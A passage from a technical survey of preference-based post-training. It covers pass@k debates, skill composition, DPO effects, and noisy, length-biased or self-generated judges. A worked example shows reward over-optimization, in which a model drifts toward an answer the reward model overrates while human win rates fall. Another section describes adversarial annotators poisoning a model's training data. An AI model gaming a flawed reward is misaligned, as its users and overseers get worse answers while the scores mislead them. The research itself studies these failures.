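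Other researchers dispute that reinforcement learning must have this effect. In ProRL (2025), Liu and colleagues argue that longer training can enable a model to solve some problems that the starting model did not solve even with extensive sampling (cited in Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*).

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at several points during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 also rose. The pass@1 figure excludes runs that failed to improve. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the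 fine-tuning causes the narrowing. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models in mathematics and still found that the pass@k curves before and after training crossed. Some of those crossings occurred at k above 32, the largest value Bansal and colleagues tested.

*KARL* (2026) describes an agent that, after three rounds of reinforcement learning, scored higher with its best of two attempts than the starting model did with its best of sixteen. The paper treats this as evidence of new capabilities. But a pass/fail task would show the same pattern if training raised the chance of success on every problem from 5% to 40%. Pass@2 after training would be 64% and pass@16 before training would be 56%, even though the starting model could already solve every problem in some attempts.

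Abdulsalam and colleagues make a stronger case with a task in which they could check every step. A small model learned to rewrite strings of symbols using fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". It then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correctly formatted solutions that ended in the right symbol. At the two hardest of five levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning on problems from only the three easier levels, the model solved problems at both of the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

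The model did so by combining steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could replace "bae" with "a" directly. The result also held for Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model, when the task was simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. Before training, it rarely solved such problems even with 1,024 attempts.

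These problems are hard because of the length limit, so the experiments show that training can produce shorter procedures, not that it can solve problems the model could not have solved at any length. They also cannot show that the successful answers had zero probability before training. If training raised the chance of success per sample from one in 10,000 to one in 10, pass@1024 before training would be about 10%, and pass@16 after training would be about 81%. Training for thousands of steps draws far more than 1,024 samples, so it can find answers that the test before training missed.

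*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes asking whether training makes accessible behavior more reliable or expands what a model can reach. "Accessible" has a definite meaning only for a given number of samples. Pass@k can show that training made an answer reachable within k samples, but no finite k can show that the model could not have produced the answer before training.

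Adding information from outside a model's own samples can also expand the range of problems it can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models on competition mathematics and other problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points over the starting models. Before each round of reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed its starting model at every k they plotted.

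### Learning on one prompt and improving on another

The formulas for win rate treat each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on one prompt can therefore make the model more likely to give a good answer to another prompt, even if it has never given that answer to that prompt.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 12345 into 23451, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, turning 23451 into 53451. The models learned each operation almost perfectly but had no training in mixing them. Qu then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two to four operations in sequence, including both kinds.

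Before reinforcement learning, Gemma-3-1B solved none of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Afterwards, its pass@1 was 47.6%. In the training logs, the starting model had solved six of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. Learning from rare successes such as these improved its answers to the test problems. A developer who looked only at the test problems would have concluded that the model had no correct answers to learn from.

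Coverage therefore matters on the training prompts, but the model need not already produce a good answer on every prompt where one will later be useful. In the logic-circuit experiment, the trained model also applied the two shortcuts needed in its training problems to all 42 relevant test circuits, which had new variable names. It correctly used a third, related shortcut on seven of nine circuits, even though no training problem had required it.

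### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning teaches new skills by combining old ones. Their models first learned individual functions, then learned through reinforcement learning to apply one function to the output of another. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that those models had already had large-scale pretraining, so the experiment cannot easily distinguish a new skill from a combination that pretraining had already made possible.

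Other results suggest that knowing the separate parts of a problem is often not enough for a model to learn to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each problem depended on the previous result. Reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five parts only if the model had first seen examples with two parts. The paper acknowledges a tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning produced strong results on separate mathematical skills, often above 69% accuracy, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that required combining two skills.

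Qu's experiment helps explain the disagreement. The table compares models with and without 100 worked examples of mixed sequences. All of them could already perform both operations separately.

| Model | Worked examples of mixed sequences | Pass@64 before reinforcement learning | Pass@1 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18.0% | 45.2% |
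| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63.3% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 7.3% | 31.1% |

Without worked examples, the two Qwen models remained at zero. A hundred examples made complete solutions common enough for reinforcement learning to reward them. Complete solutions were also a better guide to whether reinforcement learning would help than tests of separate skills. Some models that almost always failed when asked to add 3 on its own could still do so in a few full solutions, and reinforcement learning then raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%.

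Learning shorter combinations can help a model reach longer ones. Suppose a problem requires four correct choices, and the model gets each one right with probability 10%, independently of the others. It will solve that problem about once in 10,000 attempts, but it will solve a problem with only two such choices about once in 100. If practice on the shorter problems raises the probability of each correct choice to 50%, the model will solve the longer problem about once in 16 attempts.

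*Composition-RL* (2026) reports that models trained on prompts that joined two problems did better on prompts that joined three than models trained on the original problems. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4B model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30B model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

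*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained by reinforcement learning could handle more numbers than they had practiced with and could use unfamiliar arrangements of operations. They learned arrangements that divided the work evenly between subtasks before they learned deep, lopsided ones, and they still had trouble with some lopsided arrangements.

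### Pushing away from worse answers

Imitating good answers also copies their faults. In the string-rewriting task, Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a method that kept successful answers and imitated them, much as preferred-answer fine-tuning does. Imitation improved faster at first but leveled off and produced many more invalid steps.

Unlike imitation, GRPO also uses the failed answers. Suppose four of eight answers succeed, and an invalid step appears in two of the successes and all four failures. Imitation trains only on the successes, so half its examples contain the invalid step. GRPO makes the step less probable because it is more common among the failures.

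Training on the contrast between two answers can also take a model beyond the better one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer, and the researchers trained copies of it on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
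|---|---|
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring three headings to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring two headings to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, with three headings in both answers | 6.1 |

If each answer had its own adjustable probability, DPO on these pairs would only have shifted probability between answers with two headings and answers with three. In a network, the same change in parameters can encourage headings in general. As a result, DPO made the model often give a kind of answer that appeared in none of the training pairs.

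The preference was in the right direction by the experiment's own measure, but nobody had judged an answer with 81 headings. A reader who prefers three headings to two would probably dislike an answer in which almost every word is a heading. Labels on existing answers cannot show when further change in the preferred direction stops improving an answer.

The researchers found smaller gains in general ability. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of answers from weaker models. Imitating the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. In another experiment, they trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family. This raised the average to 64.3, whereas imitating its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2.

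At a larger scale, training on pairs of answers from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters produced a model that matched the average performance of Tülu 3, a strong open 8B model. The original Tülu 3 recipe used GPT-4o to compare answers from a pool that included much larger models, while this recipe always treated the 3B model's answer as better. Model size didn't reliably show which answer in a given pair was better, but it provided a useful training signal on average. Like a teacher's solutions, these pairs include outside information, because at least one of the answers comes from a model other than the one being trained.

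### The limit that remains

Transfer, new combinations and extrapolation depend on parameters that many answers share, so the ceilings for a single prompt do not apply to them. But the zero-gain result still holds, as the first step of training shows.

Let g(y) be the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of answer y fastest. Preferred-answer fine-tuning moves the parameters along the average of g over the winning answers, in which y has a share of 2 × p(y) × q(y). The average of g over all the starting model's answers is zero, because the model cannot make every answer more probable at once. The expected first step is therefore proportional to

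E[(q(y) − 1/2) × g(y)],

with the average taken over answers and training prompts. DPO on the same pairs starts in the same direction. It raises the winners and lowers the losers, whose share is 2 × p(y) × (1 − q(y)), and subtracting one average from the other gives the same expression. Reinforcement learning with q as the reward does too.

If every answer to every training prompt has q = 1/2, the expected step is zero, so training has no tendency to improve the model's answers to those prompts, and there is no improvement to transfer to others. A finite set of labels will still change the model slightly, but only by chance.

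When preference diversity is small, the first step is also small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the average above is at most the square root of preference diversity times the root-mean-square length of g. This does not cap the eventual gain, because a small step can have large effects on other prompts. Those effects depend on how the network generalizes, and they may make the answers worse.

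After one round of training on its own annotated answers, a model can therefore produce answers that were not among the samples. But it can improve only by luck unless the judge prefers some of the sampled answers to others on at least some of the training prompts.

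## Noisy, biased and self-generated judgements

Labels can differ for reasons unrelated to what people want from an answer. An annotator may misread a question, a reward model may favor long answers, and a language model may rate its own mistakes as correct. Training on such labels can improve a model's ratings from the judge that produced them much more than its ratings from anyone else.

Let q_J be the average preference of the judge who labels the training pairs, and q the average preference of the people who will use the model. Zhang and Ranganath's filter formula gives the gain from one round of preferred-answer fine-tuning as 2 × Cov(q_J, q) by the users' standard and 2 × Var(q_J) by the judge's. The ratio of the users' gain to the judge's is Cov(q_J, q) / Var(q_J), the slope of the line that best predicts q from q_J. If an extra 10 points of average preference from the judge correspond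 to only 3 extra points from users, users get three tenths of the gain the judge reports.

### Labels flipped at random

Suppose annotators reverse a random share e of their labels by mistake. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use this model of noise. An answer that should win with probability P now wins with probability (1 − e) × P + e × (1 − P), so

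q_J − 1/2 = (1 − 2e) × (q − 1/2).

The true gain shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2e. Flipping 20% of the labels removes 40% of the gain, and flipping 40% removes 80%. In the running example with answers A, B and C, flipping 20% of the labels reduces the gain from 3.5 percentage points to 2.1. If the same careless annotators also evaluate the trained model, the factor applies twice and the measured gain is 1.2 points. Random mistakes make training look less effective than it was, but they cannot turn an expected gain into a loss unless they affect more than half the labels.

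A smaller gain is also harder to distinguish from chance. In the example, a developer needs about two and a half times as many labeled pairs for the expected gain to stand out as clearly as before.

Wang and colleagues, citing Gao and colleagues (2024), put the share of noisy pairs in real preference datasets at 20% to 40%. That much noise would leave 60% to 20% of the gain, but the estimate depends on what counts as noise. Wang and colleagues assume that one answer in each pair is certainly better, so they count every minority opinion as an error. Judging by their rate of agreement, the InstructGPT labelers each picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time. If the majority is always right, the other 16% of labels are flips, and one round can reach a win rate of at most 61.2% by the majority's standard. If the minority's labels are real preferences, the maximum is the 57.5% calculated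 earlier.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that a 10% increase in flipped labels can cut alignment performance, measured by win rate, by 30%. Under the formula, flipping another ten percentage points of the labels removes a fifth of the gain if all the labels were initially correct, and a third of the remaining gain if 20% were already wrong. The reported 30% drop is similar to these losses if it refers to the gain, but if it refers to the win rate itself, real training is far more sensitive to flipped labels than the formula implies.

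Flipped labels also make reward models and DPO underestimate large differences in quality. If 20% of labels are flipped, even a unanimous preference appears in the data as odds of only 4 to 1. The usual loss gives the most weight to pairs where the model disagrees most with the label, and many of those are mislabeled. Wang and colleagues derive a corrected loss that gives such pairs almost no weight and concentrates on pairs that the model scores more closely. They report better results than earlier methods across several datasets.

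A correction of this kind needs some idea of the flip rate. One earlier method, rDPO, requires a precise estimate, and *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) tested it using the true rate, which a developer would not know. Wang and colleagues instead treat the rate as a setting to tune, and they prove that guessing too high does no harm. But the proof relies on their assumption that true preferences are certain. If people prefer one answer to another only 85% of the time, and every label is accurate, a correction set for 20% noise would train the model towards complete certainty about that pair.

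### A judge that favors long answers

More labels average out random mistakes but do not remove a consistent bias. Suppose a model answers a question in 100, 200 or 300 words, equally often, and users like all three versions equally. The judge prefers the longer of two answers 80% of the time. Its average preferences for the three versions are then 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so its labels show plenty of preference diversity. The users' average preference q is 1/2 for every version, so the covariance between the judge's average preferences and the users' is zero.

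| | Average length | Win rate by the judge | Win rate by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 200 words | 50.0% | 50% |
| One round of preferred-answer fine-tuning | 227 words | 55.3% | 50% |
| Best-of-4, keeping the longest answer | 279 words | 65.8% | 50% |

If users mildly dislike padding, preferring the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, the covariance is negative. The judge's scores do not change, but the win rate as judged by users falls to 48.2% after one round of fine-tuning and to 44.7% with best-of-4.

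If a judge favors longer answers, a developer who evaluates the model with that same judge cannot see the bias. A different judge can reveal it, unless that judge also favors length. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests a training method separately against random preference label flips and against flips that favor shorter answers.

### When stronger selection backfires

A reward model can be right about nearly all of a model's answers and still cause trouble if it greatly overrates a rare one. Suppose the starting model in the running example also gives a fourth answer, D, once in a thousand answers, in place of C. People prefer B to D 90% of the time. The reward model scores A, B and C correctly, but its score for D implies that people would prefer D even to A 90% of the time.

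The table shows the ideal RLHF solution for different strengths of the KL penalty, β.

| β | Share of answer D | Win rate by the reward model | Win rate by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| 1 | 4.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| 0.5 | 42.8% | 90.1% | 52.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 12.0% |

At first, training mostly moves probability from B and C to A, and both win rates rise. As the penalty weakens, D gets most of the probability. The win rate then keeps rising when the reward model judges but falls sharply when people do.

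This is reward over-optimization, which Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 KL penalty was meant to limit. It also appeared in Razin and colleagues' longer training runs and in Sriraman and Block's analysis of best-of-n, both described earlier.

Preferred-answer fine-tuning is much less exposed to this problem. One round can at most double D's share, from 0.1% to 0.2%, so people still see nearly the whole gain of 3.5 points. The same limit makes the method slow to find any rare answer, whether it is a good one or a bad one that the judge likes.

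### The generation–verification gap

A model that judges its own answers may lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such a judge can help using the generation–verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers the judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers.

They illustrate it with five answers to a question about a babysitter's pay, three of them correct. The judge accepts two correct answers and one wrong one. Accuracy rises from 60% among all five answers to 66.7% among the accepted ones, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. The filter formula gives the same result when correctness replaces average preference. The covariance between acceptance and correctness is 0.04, and dividing it by the acceptance rate of 0.6 gives 0.067. If the judge accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the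 gap would be zero.

The experiments used pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, because post-training might already include some self-improvement. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in two mathematics sets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and judged each answer once. In one method, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In others, the model explained its reasoning before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

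On GSM8K, Qwen-1.5 7B solved 53.2% of problems, and filtering its answers by its own reasoned verdicts added 4.1 points. Qwen-1.5 72B solved 74.6%, and filtering added 3.6 points. Because the larger model had less room to improve, Song and colleagues also measured the gain as a share of the distance to a perfect score. With reasoned scores, this relative gain rose from about zero for the 0.5B model to 15% for the 72B model, although it was slightly higher for the 4B model than for the 7B model. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions did not show the trend reliably.

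Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves. Most of the gaps they report for Qwen-1.5 0.5B are zero or negative, which supports this. But Qwen-2 0.5B gained up to 4.6 points when they kept the answers it rated most likely to be correct, and less than a point when they used reasoned judgements.

They also had models judge one another. The table gives the gap in percentage points for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, using reasoned scores.

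| Model writing the answers | Judge: 0.5B | Judge: 1.5B | Judge: 7B | Judge: 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7B | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

A stronger judge helped every model. A given judge usually helped stronger models less, because they make fewer mistakes and their mistakes are harder to spot. The smallest judge made the two largest models worse.

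Stronger judges do not help in every kind of training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained an 8B model to suppress an unwanted behavior and replaced some of its training labels with another model's. The reduction in that behavior rose from 19.5% to 39.0% with labels from a weaker model, but fell from 24.9% to 2.4% with labels from a stronger 70B model. The paper suggests that the stronger model's labels may have been a poor match for the model being trained, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

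On some tasks, Song and colleagues found almost no gap. Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of trivia questions correctly, but filtering changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. The answers varied in quality, so better filtering could have raised accuracy. The models could not identify the correct ones because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it.

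On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, most models gained nothing from filtering, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling it in. Filtering helps on such a task only if the model can do the checking. The main exception was Qwen-2 72B, which solved 8.8% of puzzles before filtering and gained 17 points from it.

Combining different kinds of judgement usually increased the gap. For Qwen-1.5 7B, filtering by the probability of "Correct" gained 7.5 points, filtering by reasoned verdicts gained 4.0, and keeping only answers that passed both gained 9.0. The two kinds of verdict had a correlation of only 0.24, so each could catch errors the other missed.

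The researchers then trained Qwen-1.5 models on the answers they had accepted and repeated the process. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for models of different sizes. On MATH, this took up to four rounds. When the 7B model judged answers by the probability of "Correct", the gap nearly disappeared after one round.

In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than their gaps predicted. The extra improvement came from learning to put answers in the format the test required, not from better mathematics. Song and colleagues warn that changes in answer length can similarly inflate apparent progress.

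Over the rounds, the 7B model became more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Correct labels prevented this loss, but a stronger judge, Qwen-1.5 72B, did not. This suggests that the loss came from judging errors. When a judge repeatedly accepts the same wrong answer, training makes the model favour that answer over others.

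### Models that reward themselves

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains on the resulting preferences. The updated model then writes and scores the next set. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the method's success. In its analysis, an answer's score is its log-probability under the current model, so the model gives higher scores to answers it is already more likely to produce.

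Their first result limits what one round can do. They count a prompt as a failure if the trained model gives its own most probable answer with probability 1/2 or less, the level at which choosing one token at a time can miss it. In the worst case, the share of prompts that fail is at least proportional to

√(C × log|Π| / n),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of samples, |Π| is the number of models that the learner has to tell apart, and C is the coverage coefficient from Huang and colleagues' work on sharpening, the average of 1/p for each prompt's most probable answer.

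Their second result covers T rounds with n new samples in each. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its most probable answer with probability 1 − δ or less is at most proportional to

1/(γ × δ × √n) × [1/√p_min + √C / (1 + √(n × p_min))^((T − 1)/2)],

again apart from logarithmic factors. In this formula, p_min is the lowest probability that the model gives to its most probable answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the best and second-best answers. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor starting model.

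The theorem's bound does not show that many rounds are better than one, though repetition may still help in practice. C is an average of 1/p over prompts, and no p is below p_min, so C cannot exceed 1/p_min. The term that disappears with more rounds is therefore never larger than the one that stays, and any number of extra rounds can at most halve the bound. For the same reason, the paper's formula for the number of rounds needed to remove the starting model's influence never gives a positive number.

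The theorem also assumes that p_min stays above zero throughout training, which partly assumes the stability it is meant to explain. Fu and colleagues work out the detailed case only for a simpler linear model, and they acknowledge that they have not extended the guarantees to full transformers, the networks behind current language models.

A larger limitation is that the theorem's definition of success ignores whether answers are correct. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and another wrong answer 25% of the time. Training that makes it give the first answer almost always is a success by this definition, although accuracy falls from 35% to nearly zero. Self-rewarding training by log-probability helps only if the model's most probable answers tend to be good. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which this reward outperformed trained reward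 models on reasoning tasks, but Huang and colleagues' test of the most probable answers, described earlier, gave more mixed results.

Fu and colleagues argue that their exponential term matches the early gains and later plateau in experiments. Song and colleagues also saw a plateau, but their models gave explicit verdicts instead of using log-probabilities, so their experiments do not test the theorem directly. The theorem also does not predict the accuracy at which progress stops, because a model that gives only one answer to each prompt has no preference diversity left, whether those answers are right or wrong.

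### Hostile annotators

Some judges may want the training to fail. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that sends malicious users to a rival's service, where the generated outputs that users choose become the next round's training data.

The change in the model's average reward, on an exponential scale, provably depends on two terms. The first is the variance of honest users' rewards, weighted by honest users' share of the population. The second is the covariance between malicious and honest users' rewards, weighted by malicious users' share. The model still improves if the covariance is positive, but it can get worse if the covariance is negative enough.

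The same reasoning applies to preferred-answer fine-tuning. If a share φ of the annotators are hostile, with average preferences q_H, the gain by honest annotators' standards is

2 × [(1 − φ) × Var(q) + φ × Cov(q, q_H)].

Hostile annotators who reverse honest preferences do as much damage as random flips at the same rate. They can do more by always choosing the response that honest annotators like less, even when the honest preference is slight. In the running example, honest annotators only slightly prefer B to C. If 20% of annotators always choose C over B and B over A, the gain falls from 3.5 points to 1.7, compared with 2.1 under random flips. These hostile annotators would need to make up about 38% of all annotators to stop improvement altogether.

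Wei and Zhang's experiments show that a well-planned attack can succeed with fewer labels. They used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and simulated users who liked airplanes most and trucks least. In each round, the model produced 50,000 images and trained on 25,000 that a reward model had helped select. The attacker could reverse 20% of the preference labels, and chose which ones to reverse to make the covariance as negative as possible without making the resulting reward model look too unusual.

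With honest labels, the generator produced more and more airplanes. Under the attack, it ended up producing mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three least popular classes, and the average reward fell steadily. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the reward rose slightly at first and then fluctuated, with large differences between runs. The formula for random flips predicts slower but continued improvement. The reward model may explain the difference, because mistakes it learns from a few flipped labels can affect every image it later scores.

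The images stayed about as clear as before, so a check on picture quality would not have revealed the attack. Adding real photographs moved the generator back towards the mix of classes in the original collection, but not towards what users preferred. Removing unusual labels is also risky, because it can discard the labels of honest users with minority tastes. Wei and Zhang tested images with an artificial scale of preferences and assumed the attacker knew how many of the reversed labels would reach the rival's training data. An attack on a language model with real users might be considerably harder.

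## What happens when annotation is repeated

A developer who wants more annotation can collect extra labels on the same pairs of answers, label more pairs from the same model, or train the model and label pairs of its new answers. Only the last option starts a new round. The other two mostly make the current round's result more reliable.

### More labels, more pairs and new rounds

Suppose the judge prefers one answer to another with probability 0.6. A single label favors that answer 60% of the time, and the majority of five independent labels favors it about 68% of the time. If the probability is exactly 0.5, the majority is equally likely to favor either answer, however many labels are collected.

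The effect of extra votes on the gain depends on how the developer uses them. If all five votes count as separate labels, they reduce noise without changing the training target. If only the majority's choice counts, the five annotators act like a single, more decisive annotator. In the running example with answers A, B and C, one round of preferred-answer fine-tuning on majority labels gives a win rate of 54.4% as judged by single votes, compared with 53.5% with single-vote labels. With unlimited votes per label, the win rate would be 55.6%, the same as best-of-2, because the majority would always pick the answer with the higher reward.

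More pairs from the same model give a better estimate of the same target, but they don't raise the expected win rate. Training longer on the same kept answers doesn't help either, because a model that already matches their frequencies has nothing more to learn from them.

In a new round, the trained model gives its answers with new probabilities, so each answer is compared with a different mix of answers and its average preference changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) treats collecting preferences as a step in every iteration of RLHF. A reward model can score new answers without more human annotation, but people may never have judged answers like those the language model has learned to give. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that name, gives this as the reason for collecting new preferences with the latest version of the model.

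### Later rounds of the running example

The table follows the running example through six ideal rounds of preferred-answer fine-tuning, with the judge's preferences between each pair unchanged.

| Round | A's share before | A's share after | Win rate over the previous model | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 17.4% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 29.3% | 55.2% | 58.6% |
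| 3 | 29.3% | 46.3% | 57.2% | 65.8% |
| 4 | 46.3% | 66.7% | 58.4% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 84.8% | 57.4% | 81.3% |
| 6 | 84.8% | 95.3% | 54.3% | 85.4% |

The gain over the previous model rises for four rounds and then falls. While A is rare, most answers are B or C, which the judge prefers about equally, so the variance of q is small. The variance is largest when A makes up about half the answers. After that, A is compared mostly with other A answers. Its average preference drops from 0.87 in the first round to 0.56 in the sixth.

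A small gain in the first round is therefore a poor guide to what repeated training can achieve. The developer in this example would gain 3.5 points after one round and more than 35 after six. If A started at 1% instead of 10%, four rounds would only bring it to about 10%, and the large gains would come later.

If all the starting model's answers are equally liked, no later round gains anything either.

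Rare answers can also disappear by chance. If A starts at 1%, it makes up about 1.8% of the kept answers after the first comparison. A sample of 20 kept answers would then have a 69% chance of containing no A. A model that copied that sample exactly would never give A again. A real network usually leaves A some probability, but perhaps too little for it to appear in later samples.

### Many small rounds and one large selection

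Two ideal rounds give the same result as a knockout tournament among four samples from the starting model. In the second round, the judge compares two answers from the trained model, each distributed like the winner of a comparison between two original samples. Likewise, five rounds match a tournament among 32 samples, which A wins 84.8% of the time in the running example.

If the judge always prefers the higher-ranked answer, the winner of the tournament is the best of the samples. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that applying best-of-n to a model M times is the same as applying best-of-n^M once. The table shows the results for n = 2, assuming the model has so many possible answers that ties are negligible. The last two columns also assume normally distributed rewards, and measure them in standard deviations above the starting model's average.

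| Rounds | Equivalent selection | Win rate over the previous model | Win rate over the starting model | Average reward | Rise in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-2 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Best-of-4 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 1.03 | 0.47 |
| 3 | Best-of-8 | 66.7% | 88.9% | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| 4 | Best-of-16 | 66.7% | 94.1% | 1.77 | 0.34 |
| 5 | Best-of-32 | 66.7% | 97.0% | 2.07 | 0.30 |

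Each model beats its predecessor two thirds of the time, although reward improves by less each time. A judge who always picks the better answer gives the same verdict whether that answer is slightly or much better, so a steady win rate over the previous model does not mean that quality is improving steadily.

With a short list of answers, the win rate over the previous model falls as well. If the judge in the running example always preferred A to B and B to C, A's share would rise from 10% to 19%, then 34%, 57%, 81% and 97%. The model would eventually answer A almost every time, so each new version would tie with the previous one.

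Five rounds of annotation and training reach the same level of selection as a 32-entry tournament, with fewer samples. The tournament uses 32 samples and 31 comparisons for every answer it keeps. Repeated training uses two samples and one comparison per kept answer in each round, but the developer has to train the model five times, and errors in training can accumulate.

Sessa and colleagues tested repeated selection on a summarization task with a T5 model. They trained the model to match the best-of-2 or best-of-4 distribution of an earlier copy of itself, and updated that copy every 1,000 steps. The reward kept rising, whereas it leveled off in runs with a single best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 target. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, both approaches did about equally well. A reward model both selected the answers and measured the results, so the experiment shows that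 the rounds combine as expected, but not that people would keep noticing an improvement. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n in best-of-n leads to reward over-optimization, and many rounds with a small n amount to a large n.

### Winning every round without making progress

The earlier proof that an ideal round cannot lower the win rate compares each model only with its predecessor. If preferences form a cycle, every new model can beat the one before it and the latest can still lose to the original.

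Suppose a model plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the developer repeats preferred-answer fine-tuning.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Win rate over the previous model | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | – | 50.0% |
| 3 | 22.4% | 60.2% | 17.4% | 53.3% | 56.2% |
| 6 | 6.2% | 40.3% | 53.5% | 56.6% | 50.4% |
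| 9 | 18.5% | 2.2% | 79.4% | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| 12 | 78.4% | 0.6% | 21.0% | 61.9% | 44.1% |

Each of the twelve new models beats the one before it, but after nine rounds, the model beats the starting model only 41.5% of the time. The model first plays a lot of rock, so training favors paper. Once it plays a lot of paper, training favors scissors, and then rock again.

The swings also grow. Each round multiplies the three probabilities by numbers that average 1, so the product of the probabilities never rises, and it falls unless the probabilities are equal. The product is largest when the model plays each option a third of the time. That is also the only strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time, and repeated training moves the model away from it.

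Preferences between a language model's answers are unlikely to be this cyclic. If a judge also prefers some answers to all the others, the model can still come to produce mostly those answers. But a series of wins over the previous version is weak evidence of progress by itself. Comparing each new model with several older ones would reveal a cycle.

### Where repeated selection ends

When a single reward governs the judge's choices, cycles are impossible and repeated selection converges. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives the limit. Its example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users choose one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures have ended up in a public dataset that could train later models. The users are therefore in effect annotators, even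 if nobody intended their choices to be used for training.

In the analysis, a model produces K candidates, and a user picks each with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. The next model learns to imitate the picks. With K = 2, this is preferred-answer fine-tuning with a Bradley–Terry judge. Each round satisfies

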